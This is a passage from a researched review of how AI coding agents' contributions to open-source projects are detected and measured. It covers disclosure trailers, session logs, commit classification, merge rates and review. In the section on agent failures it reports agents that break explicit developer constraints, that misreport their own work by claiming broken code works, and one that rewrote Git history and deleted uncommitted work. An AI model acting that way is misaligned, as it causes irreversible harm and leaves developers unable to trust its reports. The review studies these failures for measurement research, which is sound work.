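GitHub's figures hint that detection misses a lot of AI use. If 18 million agent-started pull requests were 17% of the March total, about 90 million others had no detected agent. The same calculation for September gives up to 165 million others. The exact number depends on how far above 40% the agents' share was, but the number of pull requests with no detected agent almost certainly rose. People may have opened many more pull requests without AI within those six months, and older bots that update dependencies may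 have become more active, but undetected AI use is at least as plausible an explanation. AI World reports a similar rise in its critical repositories, where pull requests attributed to humans went from about 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months before declining for two months from March. AI World suggests that generative AI tools supported many of these pull requests.

### A few repositories, mostly two tools

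Marked commits are concentrated in a few projects, so an average across projects describes very few of them. Among the critical repositories, ten account for 40.8% of the year's marked commits and a hundred for 84.9%, while more than 80% of the active repositories have none. RedMonk's sample is similarly uneven. Two of its fifteen projects have 73% of the marked commits, and almost half have none.

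Agent use is so concentrated that one company's decision can change the result for a whole field. Packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, seem to have some of the highest rates of agent use, with markers on 6.84% of commits. But repositories under six owners, including Microsoft, Azure and .NET, account for 2,716 of the 2,842 marked commits. Without those repositories, the share is 0.88%. Use also comes in bursts. The Python tool isort had 49 commits by Copilot's agent in March 2026 and none afterwards.

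In the critical repositories, the use of agents to assist people also appears to have grown more than the use of agents that work alone. Commits that declare AI assistance, usually in a co-author trailer, rose from 0.08% of all commits in August 2025 to 4.92% in July 2026. Commits with an agent as the author made up 0.40% at the start of that period and 0.41% at the end, with a peak of 1.33% in between. RedMonk likewise found more declared assistance than agent authorship.

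The split between agent-authored commits and declared assistance largely reflects how two tools are credited, so it does not show that developers supervise agents closely and rarely let them work alone. Copilot's agent makes commits under its own name and produced nearly all the agent-authored commits (4,613 of about 4,650). Claude Code, which produced most of the declared assistance, usually appears only as co-author, even when it has written every line. The same amount of supervision would therefore appear as authorship with one tool and as assistance with the other.

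### Who declares AI use?

Whether an agent's work is visible depends first on its settings. Users can turn off Claude Code's signature and, as Robbes and colleagues point out, change the prefix Codex gives its branches. Most developers probably keep the defaults, so a tool that signs its work automatically looks more popular than one that doesn't, even if people use both equally.

Project rules can also encourage or discourage disclosure. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were still active, were not copies of other repositories and had at least 100 commits. They searched contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", removed false matches by hand, and also looked for dedicated policy files.

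Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions: 51% explicitly welcome them and 27% permit them without encouraging them. The other 22% discourage AI use to varying degrees. The social network software Mastodon says it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the typesetting program Typst refuses any change that an AI model implemented.

Hora and Robbes classify 60 of the policies (51%) as requiring disclosure. That is 6% of the repositories they searched, so the search found no such rule in most of these popular projects. The 60 include some softer requests. Electron, a framework for desktop applications, is among them, although its policy only encourages disclosure. Other projects ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, which leaves contributors to decide what counts. Four projects explicitly do not require disclosure,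 including the database ClickHouse, which compares AI to a keyboard.

AI use may not appear in the commit data even when a contributor follows a project's disclosure rule. Electron asks for a trailer in the commit message, but several projects, including Deno and Biome, ask for a note in the pull request, which a scan of commits would miss.

The study also found that 74% of the policies require a human in the loop, usually someone who reviews and understands the code before submitting it. The Python tool uv forbids autonomous agents, and Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, requires a real person to open every pull request. A contributor who follows such a rule submits the work from a personal account and mentions the agent in a commit trailer, if at all. Such rules would reduce the number of commits that list an agent as the author, even if agents wrote just as much code.

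Some contributors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix already tested in production. De Icaza disclosed the use of AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) concludes that such rules punish honest contributors and push others to pretend that they typed everything themselves. One person's experience doesn't show how many people hide their AI use. Some projects do seem to expect contributors to worry about disclosure. Deno promises that there is no penalty for using AI, and Electron says that it doesn't use disclosure to police people's tools.

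A project that bans AI contributions has no marked commits whether contributors obey the ban or ignore it without disclosing their AI use. Some AI-assisted work may never reach the project. De Icaza's team, for example, keeps useful patches in its own copy of Godot instead of arguing about the policy.

### Can a maintainer see more than a scan?

De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI in some way. This is many times the share of marked commits in any of the large samples, but both kinds of figure can be accurate.

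In a hypothetical project, 80% of the 100 pull requests received involve AI. The maintainers merge 40 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20, squashing each into one commit, and add 45 commits of their own without AI. AI was therefore involved in 40% of the 100 commits that landed on the main branch. If only five of those 40 AI-assisted commits still have a marker, a scan for markers would detect AI in 5% of the commits. The gap between 80% and 5% comes from unmarked AI use, rejected pull requests and the maintainers' own commits.

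De Icaza's figure also uses a much broader definition than the scans do. "Involving AI" could include someone who asked a chatbot to explain a bug and then wrote the fix by hand. The figure is an impression from a single library, with no published count behind it. But a maintainer sees how contributors respond to criticism, which can reveal AI use that a search for trailers would miss. De Icaza describes people who paste review comments into a chat session and send back whatever it produces.

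RedMonk offers a similar explanation for its low count. It says maintainers' accounts of AI's effects are generally grim, and suggests that the only reason AI slop (low-quality generated contributions) hasn't overrun the code is that maintainers aren't committing it. Counts of commits and counts of incoming pull requests therefore measure different things. The work of reviewing AI contributions can grow quickly while their share of the finished code stays small.

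### What a rising count can mean

In the critical repositories, the share of commits with a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, about elevenfold. If false matches are rare, the visible share is roughly

visible share = share of commits that used AI × share of those that declare it.

The visible share alone cannot show whether AI use, disclosure, or both changed. If half of all AI-assisted commits were labeled as such throughout the year, actual use rose from 0.96% to 10.64%. But the data would be the same if use had stayed at 10.64% while disclosure rose from 4.5% to 50%, or if use had risen from 3.2% to 10.64% while disclosure rose from 15% to 50%.

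RedMonk thinks greater use of AI and greater disclosure of it both likely contributed to the growth, but sees no realistic way to separate their effects with its data. The wider scan helps because it counts each tool separately. Most of the rise came early in 2026, when co-author trailers from Claude Code increased from 97 in December to 2,037 in March and spread from 39 repositories to 190. Over the same months, Cursor's trailers rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If developers had simply become more open about using AI, trailers from the other tools should have become common too. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, which makes a real increase in Claude Code use more plausible.

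Growth in Claude Code use can overstate growth in AI use, because a developer who switches to it from a tool that leaves no trace adds to the count without using more AI. Instruction files are a useful check because they don't depend on whether an agent signs its commits. The share of critical repositories with such a file rose from 0.07% in March 2025 to 6.21% in July 2026, growing fastest in 2026. Together with the trailers, this is good evidence that more projects were using agents, but it doesn't show how much use grew.

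A changed default can raise a count without any change in behaviour, as VS Code's automatic Copilot trailers could in spring 2026. Such a change should cause a sudden jump in one tool's trailers across many unrelated projects on the day of a software update, without a matching rise in instruction files. Researchers can look for this pattern if they report each tool separately and record when its defaults changed.

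A flat share is just as hard to interpret. After March 2026, the marked share in the critical repositories stopped climbing and stayed between 4.58% and 5.32% through July. Across GitHub, agents' share of pull requests kept rising, and EconoTimes reports that GitHub saw activity pick up around June. GitHub links this to better models, a wider range of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud. The maintainers of critical packages may have accepted no more agent work than before, or more of their contributors may have turned the trailers off.

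## Can the record show what the developer wanted and who did the work?

Researchers use "intent" in two ways. It can mean what a developer asked for, such as Ana's request to fix the leap-year bug without changing how other programs call her library. It can also mean the purpose a researcher assigns to a finished commit, which for Ana's commit would be "bug fix". Researchers can assign a purpose to any commit by reading its message and the changed lines. They can recover the request only from a record made before the commit, which most projects don't publish.

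### Where requests leave a trace

The most direct public record of what a developer wanted is an issue that the developer assigns to an agent as its prompt, but few pull requests in AIDev's curated subset link to an issue. Even when one does, the issue may have been written by a user describing a symptom, and the maintainer may have given instructions for the fix elsewhere.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can show that a developer had forbidden something before an agent did it, but they rarely give the reason for a particular change.

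Some projects also save plans. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) documents the development of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python program written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models. The agent kept a to-do list in the project and often cited it in commit messages, so Leith could look up the plan behind a commit. An agent's saved plan may differ from what the developer asked for.

Developers sometimes describe the AI's role in a code comment. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, collected 35,361 comments that mention AI use and classified 500 by hand. They could not tell what the AI had contributed in 48 of the 500. The task was unclear in 97, although the published task counts add up to 544 instead of 500. A comment such as "Suggested by CoPilot" shows that someone accepted a suggestion, but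 not what they had asked for.

Session logs are much more complete. They contain the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and the actions it took, in order. Few developers publish them, so research based on logs covers an unusual group.

### What SWE-chat records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection that links session logs to commits. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million agent actions such as editing a file or running a command. The developers had all installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session on a separate branch of the repository and links it to the resulting commits.

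Entire also takes temporary snapshots while the developer and the agent work. It compares these with the commit to estimate which committed lines came from each. Baumann and colleagues use these estimates to sort sessions into three groups.

| Type of session | Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | None | 25.0% |
| Collaborative | Some, but under 99% | 33.9% |
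| "Vibe coding" | 99% or more | 41.1% |

Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines on average, but in most sessions either the agent or the developer wrote nearly all of them. In sessions where the developer wrote all the committed code, the agent did other work, such as explaining code, finding bugs or running Git commands. A count of agent-written lines leaves out this work. Across all sessions, the most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts), ahead of requests to create new code (12.1%).

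The commit history can also contain no trace of the agent. Leith found that 57.1% of the 205 repositories in SWE-chat's first release had no AI-authored commits, although each had at least one logged agent session. Some of those sessions led only to human-written code, but others probably produced agent code that was recorded under a person's name.

Line attribution records who typed a line, so it credits the agent with a line even if the developer dictated it word for word. It also becomes unreliable when the developer and the agent edit the same file at the same time.

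### How much agent code do developers keep?

Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' code reached a commit by replaying each agent's edits in order, labelling every line by its origin and checking which lines were still there at the end. Of the lines agents produced, 59.4% reached commits. Developers left out 29.8%, and agents replaced most of the remaining 10.8% before the commit.

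Even these categories can hide who made a decision. Agents usually overwrote their own code after a developer objected. The list of leap years would therefore count as code that the agent replaced, even though Ana rejected it.

Survival was higher in vibe-coding sessions (65.0%) than in collaborative ones (55.9%). The agents may have produced more suitable code in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less carefully. The log can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't record how closely anyone read the code.

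These figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that could be matched clearly to particular commits. They probably overstate how much agent code is useful, because a developer who abandons a session without committing anything may leave no log. A smaller error in the other direction comes from counting rewritten or moved code as lost. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent code by hand, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

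The release matters too, because several papers cite the first one, from April 2026, and its results are quite different.

| | April 2026 release | September 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions that used Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-produced code that survived into commits | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Turns in which the user pushed back | 41% | 45.7% |

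More code survived in the second release, which could be due to better models or to its different mix of developers and agents. The share of vibe-coding sessions also rose, from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, and hundreds of new repositories were added.

The sample is also far from typical of open-source developers. Its 589 users all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

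### How closely do developers supervise agents?

Logs usually show a lot of back-and-forth behind a commit written almost entirely by an agent, even though the commit may look like the result of a single prompt. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

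The agent's share of the code is a poor measure of how much a person directed the work. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code, and developers typed more prompt text per committed line when vibe coding than in the other kinds of session.

Developers give some of that direction before the agent has written anything. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which it proposes a plan before it edits files. The action that ends this mode made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many developers evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it could start. The commit would contain only the approach that replaced the plan.

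Baumann and colleagues count cases in which the developer changed the requirements partway through, so pushback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. They used a language model to identify pushback, which matched the human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts. The evidence that developers often redirect agents is strong, but the exact rate is uncertain.

### The security comparison

Baumann and colleagues also looked for security problems in the committed code. They ran Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that searches code for risky patterns, on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the files the commit changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones.

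Nobody confirmed that each warning was a real vulnerability. A third of the warnings came from one rule, which flags automated workflows that refer to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later move to different code. Developers may also give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves, and some kinds of code trigger more warnings than others.

The line counts may also distort the comparison. The overall rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines. If that figure pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits can account for at most about 6% of them, even though vibe coding made up 41.1% of sessions. Some of the other commits must then be very large. If those contain copied libraries or generated files, they would add many lines but few warnings, and the rates for the other two groups would look too low. The result is a good reason to check agent code for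 security problems, but it doesn't show that the agents caused the whole difference.

### When the agent misses what the developer meant

Even a complete log contains only what the developer typed, and people often want something they haven't spelled out. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a developer's stated instructions and their intentions, or what they want. They study misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between a developer and an agent that becomes visible when the developer objects.

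The study covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors. The other 5,785 were terminal sessions from the older SWE-chat data, so the results don't reflect the September release. A language model searched each session for misalignment, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 of the 29,896 candidate episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

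The most common problem, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit constraint. In 27.0%, it misread what the developer meant, and 44.1% of those cases involved an instruction that left out something important. An episode could belong to more than one category. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages. Someone who saw only that code might have concluded that the developer had asked for endless scrolling.

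Agents also misreported their own work in 22.6% of episodes, typically by claiming that something worked when it didn't. Researchers should be careful about treating an agent's summary as evidence of what it did. If Ana's agent writes in a pull request that all the tests pass, a researcher needs the test results to verify it.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. These severity ratings are fairly rough, since the model matched the expert labels only 64% of the time.

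Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation, and in 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The other problems may also have been solved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, and they may fix a small mistake in the editor without mentioning it.

Tang and colleagues found about one misalignment episode for every 20 user turns in terminal sessions, while SWE-chat's first release reported pushback in 41% of turns. The two studies count different things. One episode can include several objections, and a developer who pushes back may have changed their mind rather than been misunderstood. Researchers can see disagreements in the logs, but they have to decide what counts as one.

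### Errors that disappear before the commit

Leith measured how often an agent makes a mistake and fixes it before committing, which the commit history normally can't show. No person wrote any of Extractor's code or tests. Its record includes 210 commits, 25 sessions and 678 user instructions.

Leith searched the logs for cases in which a test failed, the agent edited the code and an overlapping test then passed. Some of these failures were deliberate, because an agent may check that a test works by breaking the code, confirming that the test fails and then undoing the change. Leith used a language model to separate these cases from real errors, then manually checked every error the model identified.

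The agent generated code on 105 occasions. On 15 of them (14.3%), it introduced a real error that it corrected before committing. Eight of the errors were mistakes in the tests, and four were in the program itself. In the other three cases, the agent had made a correct change but failed to update the tests or scripts that depended on it. A study of only the commits would have missed all 15 errors.

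The rate describes one unusual program and one developer working with Claude, and it includes only errors that the agent's own tests caught. No comparable figure exists for people, who also fix many mistakes before they commit, so the result doesn't show that the agent made more errors than a person would have.

The logs also show how much the user contributed to Extractor without writing any of its code. The user asked for plans, questioned the agent's explanations and set general rules, including that the tool "should not depend on hardcoded memory addresses". Such a rule can shape a whole program, but a study of authorship would attribute every line of Extractor to Claude and miss the user's contribution.

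### The purpose of a finished commit

When there is no session log, researchers usually study the second kind of intent and classify commits by purpose. Software maintenance research has traditionally used a few broad categories. Rahman and colleagues define four, illustrated here with Ana's date library:

- **Corrective** changes fix a defect, such as the library's rejection of 29 February.
- **Perfective** changes improve something that already works, for example by making the date reader faster.
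- **Adaptive** changes add functionality or meet new requirements, such as support for another date format.
- **Preventive** changes reduce the risk of future problems, for example by adding a check that catches invalid dates early.

Studies don't always define these words the same way. In the older definition that Leith cites, an adaptive change responds to something outside the program, such as a new operating system. A new date format could count as adaptive in one study and perfective in another, so researchers need to check the definitions before comparing percentages.

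Many commits also have more than one purpose. If Ana fixes the bug, tidies the surrounding code and adds a test, the researcher has to choose the main purpose or split the commit. None of the four labels would show her requirement that the fix must not affect other programs.

The label also doesn't show what prompted the work. Leith used the logs to trace each Extractor commit to its trigger. One language model attributed 71 of the 210 commits to reviews of code or tests that already worked, and another attributed 76. Someone reading only a commit's message might not be able to tell whether its author was responding to a failure or looking for improvements.

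### Keyword rules and language models

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested several ways of classifying the purpose of code changes. They studied 5,303 commits that were the first to modify lines from earlier agent or human pull requests. Their results therefore describe why people and agents later changed the code, not why the original authors wrote it.

The keyword rules first look for standard labels at the start of a commit message, such as "fix:" or "feat:" (for a new feature). If there is no such label, they search the whole message for words and phrases associated with each purpose, starting with those for corrective changes. This is fast and takes little computing power, but the keywords often don't reflect the commit's actual purpose. For example, one commit message began "fix: update PHP SDK code style", but the commit only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The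 rules classified it as corrective, while two of three language models classified it as perfective.

The team compared the rules and the models with human labels for 618 commits, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how often two raters agree, after allowing for the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two raters agree on 80% of commits and would agree on 35% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.69. If almost all the commits belonged to one category, chance agreement might be 70%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.33.

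| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules and human labels | 0.38 |
| Three individual language models and human labels | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two people who labelled the same 100 commits | 0.68 |

The models' labels matched the human labels about as closely as two people's labels matched each other. The match was just as close when the models were given only the commit message and not the changed code, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74. Their advantage over the keyword rules therefore came from interpreting the message better rather than from access to the code.

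This makes the models a good substitute for keyword rules, but a high kappa shows only that two raters agree, and both may be wrong. All three models assigned the same label to 521 of the 618 commits, and that label matched the human one 86.0% of the time. When only two models agreed, their label matched 54.3% of the time, so those commits most need a person to read them.

Agents often write commit messages, and a misleading one can also fool both people and models. Leith found that roughly one in four or five of Claude's replies to the user contained at least one factual error. Commit messages may be more accurate than these replies, but researchers should still compare them with the code.

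### How "Co-authored-by" became a sign of preventive work

An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues shows how a small mistake in a keyword search can make agents and people look different. One of its keywords for preventive changes was "auth", which can refer to authentication (checking a user's identity). When the search also matched text inside longer words, it found "auth" in "Co-authored-by", the trailer that agents add to commits.

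Commits with that trailer could therefore be classified as preventive even if they were unrelated to security. Under this rule, preventive changes made up 29.7% of the commits that modified agent code and 18.8% of those that modified human code. The measured difference in purpose between the two groups was about twice as large as with a search for whole words only.

The trailer is especially risky here because researchers also use it to find agents. If a purpose classifier is given the same trailer, it can treat an agent's involvement as evidence about the kind of work. Researchers can prevent this by removing trailers before they classify the messages.

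### Is agent code changed more often to fix defects?

The choice of classifier also affects how often later changes appear to fix defects. The next table shows the share of modifying commits that each method classed as corrective, grouped by who wrote the modified code.

| Method | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | Devin | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 36.2% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
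| Majority vote of three models | 23.1% | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote, corrected for errors | 24.0% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Human labels | 28.1% | 19.3% | 21.1% |

Rahman and colleagues used the 618 human labels to estimate how often the models mislabel each category as another. They then corrected the majority vote by calculating which true shares would most likely have produced the reported ones. Daniotti and colleagues used the same idea to correct their estimate of how many Python functions AI had written.

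After this correction, about 24% of the changes to both agent and human code were corrective. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20–28% for the first group of agents, 20–29% for Devin and 21–27% for the human baseline. The correction removes the apparent evidence for a large difference, but the intervals are wide enough that the rates could still differ by several percentage points.

The human labels seem to give a different result, with a corrective share of 28.1% for the first group of agents and 21.1% for the human baseline, but this gap probably came from the particular commits in the sample. In the majority vote, the gap in corrective changes was 6.6 points among the labelled commits and almost zero among the commits that nobody had labelled. The difference in overall purpose between these groups was also no longer statistically significant after correcting for two comparisons.

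### Delegation, supervision and responsibility

An agent's trailer on a commit suggests that a developer delegated something, but it doesn't show whether the developer let the agent make the decisions or only had it write the code.

Neither the choice of agent nor the account that opened a pull request shows much about how closely a person supervised the work. Researchers sometimes use the choice of agent to judge supervision. Rahman and colleagues, for example, call Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code "human-supervised" and Devin "fully-autonomous". These labels describe how people generally use the products, and the team acknowledges that it can't verify how closely anyone supervised a particular pull request. In the first half of 2026, the share of pull requests opened by the agent's own account ranged from 0% for Codex to 98% for Copilot, which reflects how the products work more than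 how independently the agents acted.

Git's committer field often doesn't identify who took responsibility for a change. In 4,693 of the 5,291 modifying commits for which Rahman and colleagues had committer data, the committer was GitHub's web account, which the site uses when someone merges a pull request in the browser. No agent was listed as the committer in any of the 5,291.

GitHub separately records who merged the pull request, so a project knows whom to ask about the change, but the record doesn't show whether that person read or understood the code. Many projects' AI policies make the human contributor responsible for reading and understanding the code, regardless of who wrote it. If Ana's library had such a policy, she would be responsible for the leap-year fix even if the agent had written every line.

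## What do merge rates and review comments say about human review?

GitHub marks a pull request as merged when someone with permission accepts it, or when an automatic rule does, for example once all the tests pass. A merge therefore doesn't show that anyone read the code, that the code is correct or that the project needed it. A rejection is ambiguous too, since a maintainer may close a sound change because it duplicates someone else's. Researchers still use merge rates to compare agents with people, and use comments and approvals to judge how closely people check agents' work.

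### Authors often merge their own changes

In much of the public work with agents, the person who proposes a change also merges it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) checked 2,019 pull requests from 194 users of Claude Code. The users had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. About half of the sample came from people with no public role in the repository, who had also merged nearly all of their own accepted changes. Outsiders can't merge changes, so many of these people probably had a role that GitHub doesn't display.

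Hua's main experiment suggests that merge rates can be a poor measure of code quality. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

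Hua concludes that the higher benchmark score didn't lead to more finished work. But before Fable 5 came out, these users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise even if the model wrote much better code.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* sorts pull requests by whether a person or an agent started the work and which of them approved the merge. These categories show who had the authority to stop a change, but they don't distinguish an independent reviewer from a developer who accepts their own agent's work.

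### Merge rates depend on the sample

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 projects with 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. The agent pull requests date from the first two months after Claude Code's release in February 2025. The projects merged 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent ones and 58.5% of the human ones were merged without further changes.

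The 54.9% figure excludes rejected pull requests. When those are included, projects accepted about 46% of agent pull requests unchanged, compared with 53% of human ones. These figures also exclude any corrections that developers made before opening the pull request. When developers revised an agent's pull request, they most often fixed bugs (47.7%) or updated documentation (29.0%).

Matching by author removes differences between developers but not between tasks. The agent pull requests involved tests more often than the human ones (18.8% against 4.5%), and some of the human ones were up to ten months older.

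The gap is wider for changes meant to make software run faster. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) finds that projects merged 54.4% of agents' pull requests and 73.3% of people's.

For infrastructure code, which describes servers and networks in files, whether agents have a higher or lower merge rate than humans can depend on the method. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) separates "silent" from "disclosed" agents. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests, 8.5 percentage points above the human rate. But when the study compared pull requests within the same repository and adjusted for size, date and type of tool, the silent agents' rate was 4.0 points below the human rate. The disclosed agents' rate went from 2.6 points below the human rate to 10.4 points below. Agents evidently worked more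 in repositories that merge most of the pull requests they receive.

Differences between agents are larger than most of these gaps. In AIDev's subset of popular repositories, projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). The next table combines merge rates from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) with completion times from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

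| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 2 hours |

Codex has so many pull requests that it largely determines the subset's average merge rate. Without Codex, the rate falls from 71.5% to 50.9%.

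Claude Code's 59.0% merge rate is also far below the 83.8% in the matched study. AIDev's subset covers more popular projects and includes pull requests that were still open, while the matched study accepted projects with ten stars and excluded open pull requests. Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, found a rate of 84.2% in a search of all public pull requests on 1 October 2025. Each figure describes different projects, so none of them is Claude Code's true merge rate.

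*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used 64 features to model which of 40,214 pull requests were merged. The submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors for both agent and human pull requests.

### How drafts reverse a ranking

GitHub lets people and agents open a pull request as a draft, which signals that the work isn't finished. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready. Whether a study counts drafts can therefore change which agent has the highest merge rate.

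Robbes and colleagues give an example from PRArena, a website that tracks agents' merge rates. On 20 October 2025, it showed a merge rate of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Copilot's rate was 93.1% when drafts were excluded. Earlier that month, Willison had found a similar gap in searches that included drafts, with rates of 84.2% for Codex and 61.5% for Copilot.

Copilot's merge rate was 63.2% for all pull requests and 93.1% excluding drafts. Of every 1,000 pull requests, people had merged 632. Drafts can't be merged, so there were about 679 finished pull requests (632 / 0.931). The other 321 or so were drafts, and only about 47 finished pull requests remained unmerged.

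Copilot tends to revise its work in public, while Codex tends to do so in private. A failed Copilot attempt therefore lowers its merge rate if drafts count, but a failed Codex attempt may never reach GitHub. Suppose Codex's users privately discarded 321 of every 1,000 attempts and opened pull requests for the other 679. At a merge rate of 86.6%, they would merge 588, or 58.8% of all attempts, which is below Copilot's 63.2%.

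The number of discarded Codex attempts is unknown, and some of Copilot's drafts were work in progress that people merged later. Including drafts counts Copilot's unfinished work against it, while excluding them removes many of its failures, so neither way of counting makes the two agents comparable.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines who commented on the pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. It also compares agent and human pull requests in repositories that had both. The table shows the paper's counts as shares of all pull requests.

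| Review by | Agent pull requests, all popular repositories | Agent pull requests, shared repositories | Human pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Duma and colleagues found that, within shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. This comparison is more informative than the result they emphasise, that most agent pull requests had no review and AI dominated the reviews of the rest. People's comments differed more clearly. About 26% of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Comments that weren't commands to an agent or another tool, which include remarks as short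 as "thanks", averaged 0.6 per reviewed agent pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human one.

These figures probably miss a lot of review. The study covers 39,122 comments on agent pull requests, and *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* reports exactly that number of general discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev stores 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments on specific lines separately. If Duma and colleagues used only the general comments, a pull request that a maintainer approved without leaving a general comment would count as unreviewed.

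Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, included formal reviews and found a much larger gap. They compared AIDev's agent pull requests with 174,567 human ones from the same repositories and period. They also used Git's record of who last changed each line to check whether the person opening a pull request already had code in the project.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged | Merged ones with no feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
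|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 55.3% | 1.7% | 2.42 days |
| A leading contributor, with an agent | 73.2% | 60.7% | 1.03 days |
| Someone with no earlier code, with an agent | 84.8% | 86.8% | 0.18 days |
| A leading contributor, no detected agent | 89.7% | 14.7% | 2.32 days |
| Someone with no earlier code, no detected agent | 78.4% | 23.0% | 3.68 days |

Without agents, newcomers wait longer and have fewer changes merged than leading contributors, defined as the half of existing contributors who own the most code. With agents, newcomers wait less and have more changes merged than leading contributors. Gao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may use agents for easy tasks.

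But many of these "newcomers" may not be new. Gao and colleagues measured code ownership just before a repository's first agent pull request and did not link usernames belonging to the same person. A maintainer who joined later, or who commits under another name, could therefore count as someone with no earlier code. The newcomers' quick merges fit that explanation, because a maintainer can merge immediately.

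The difference between 1.7% and 86.8% also reflects whose account opened the pull request. Ana's comments on a pull request from Copilot's account count as feedback from another person, but if she uses Codex under her own account, the same comments count as the author's. GitHub also doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so she couldn't record an approval of Codex's work even if she had read every line.

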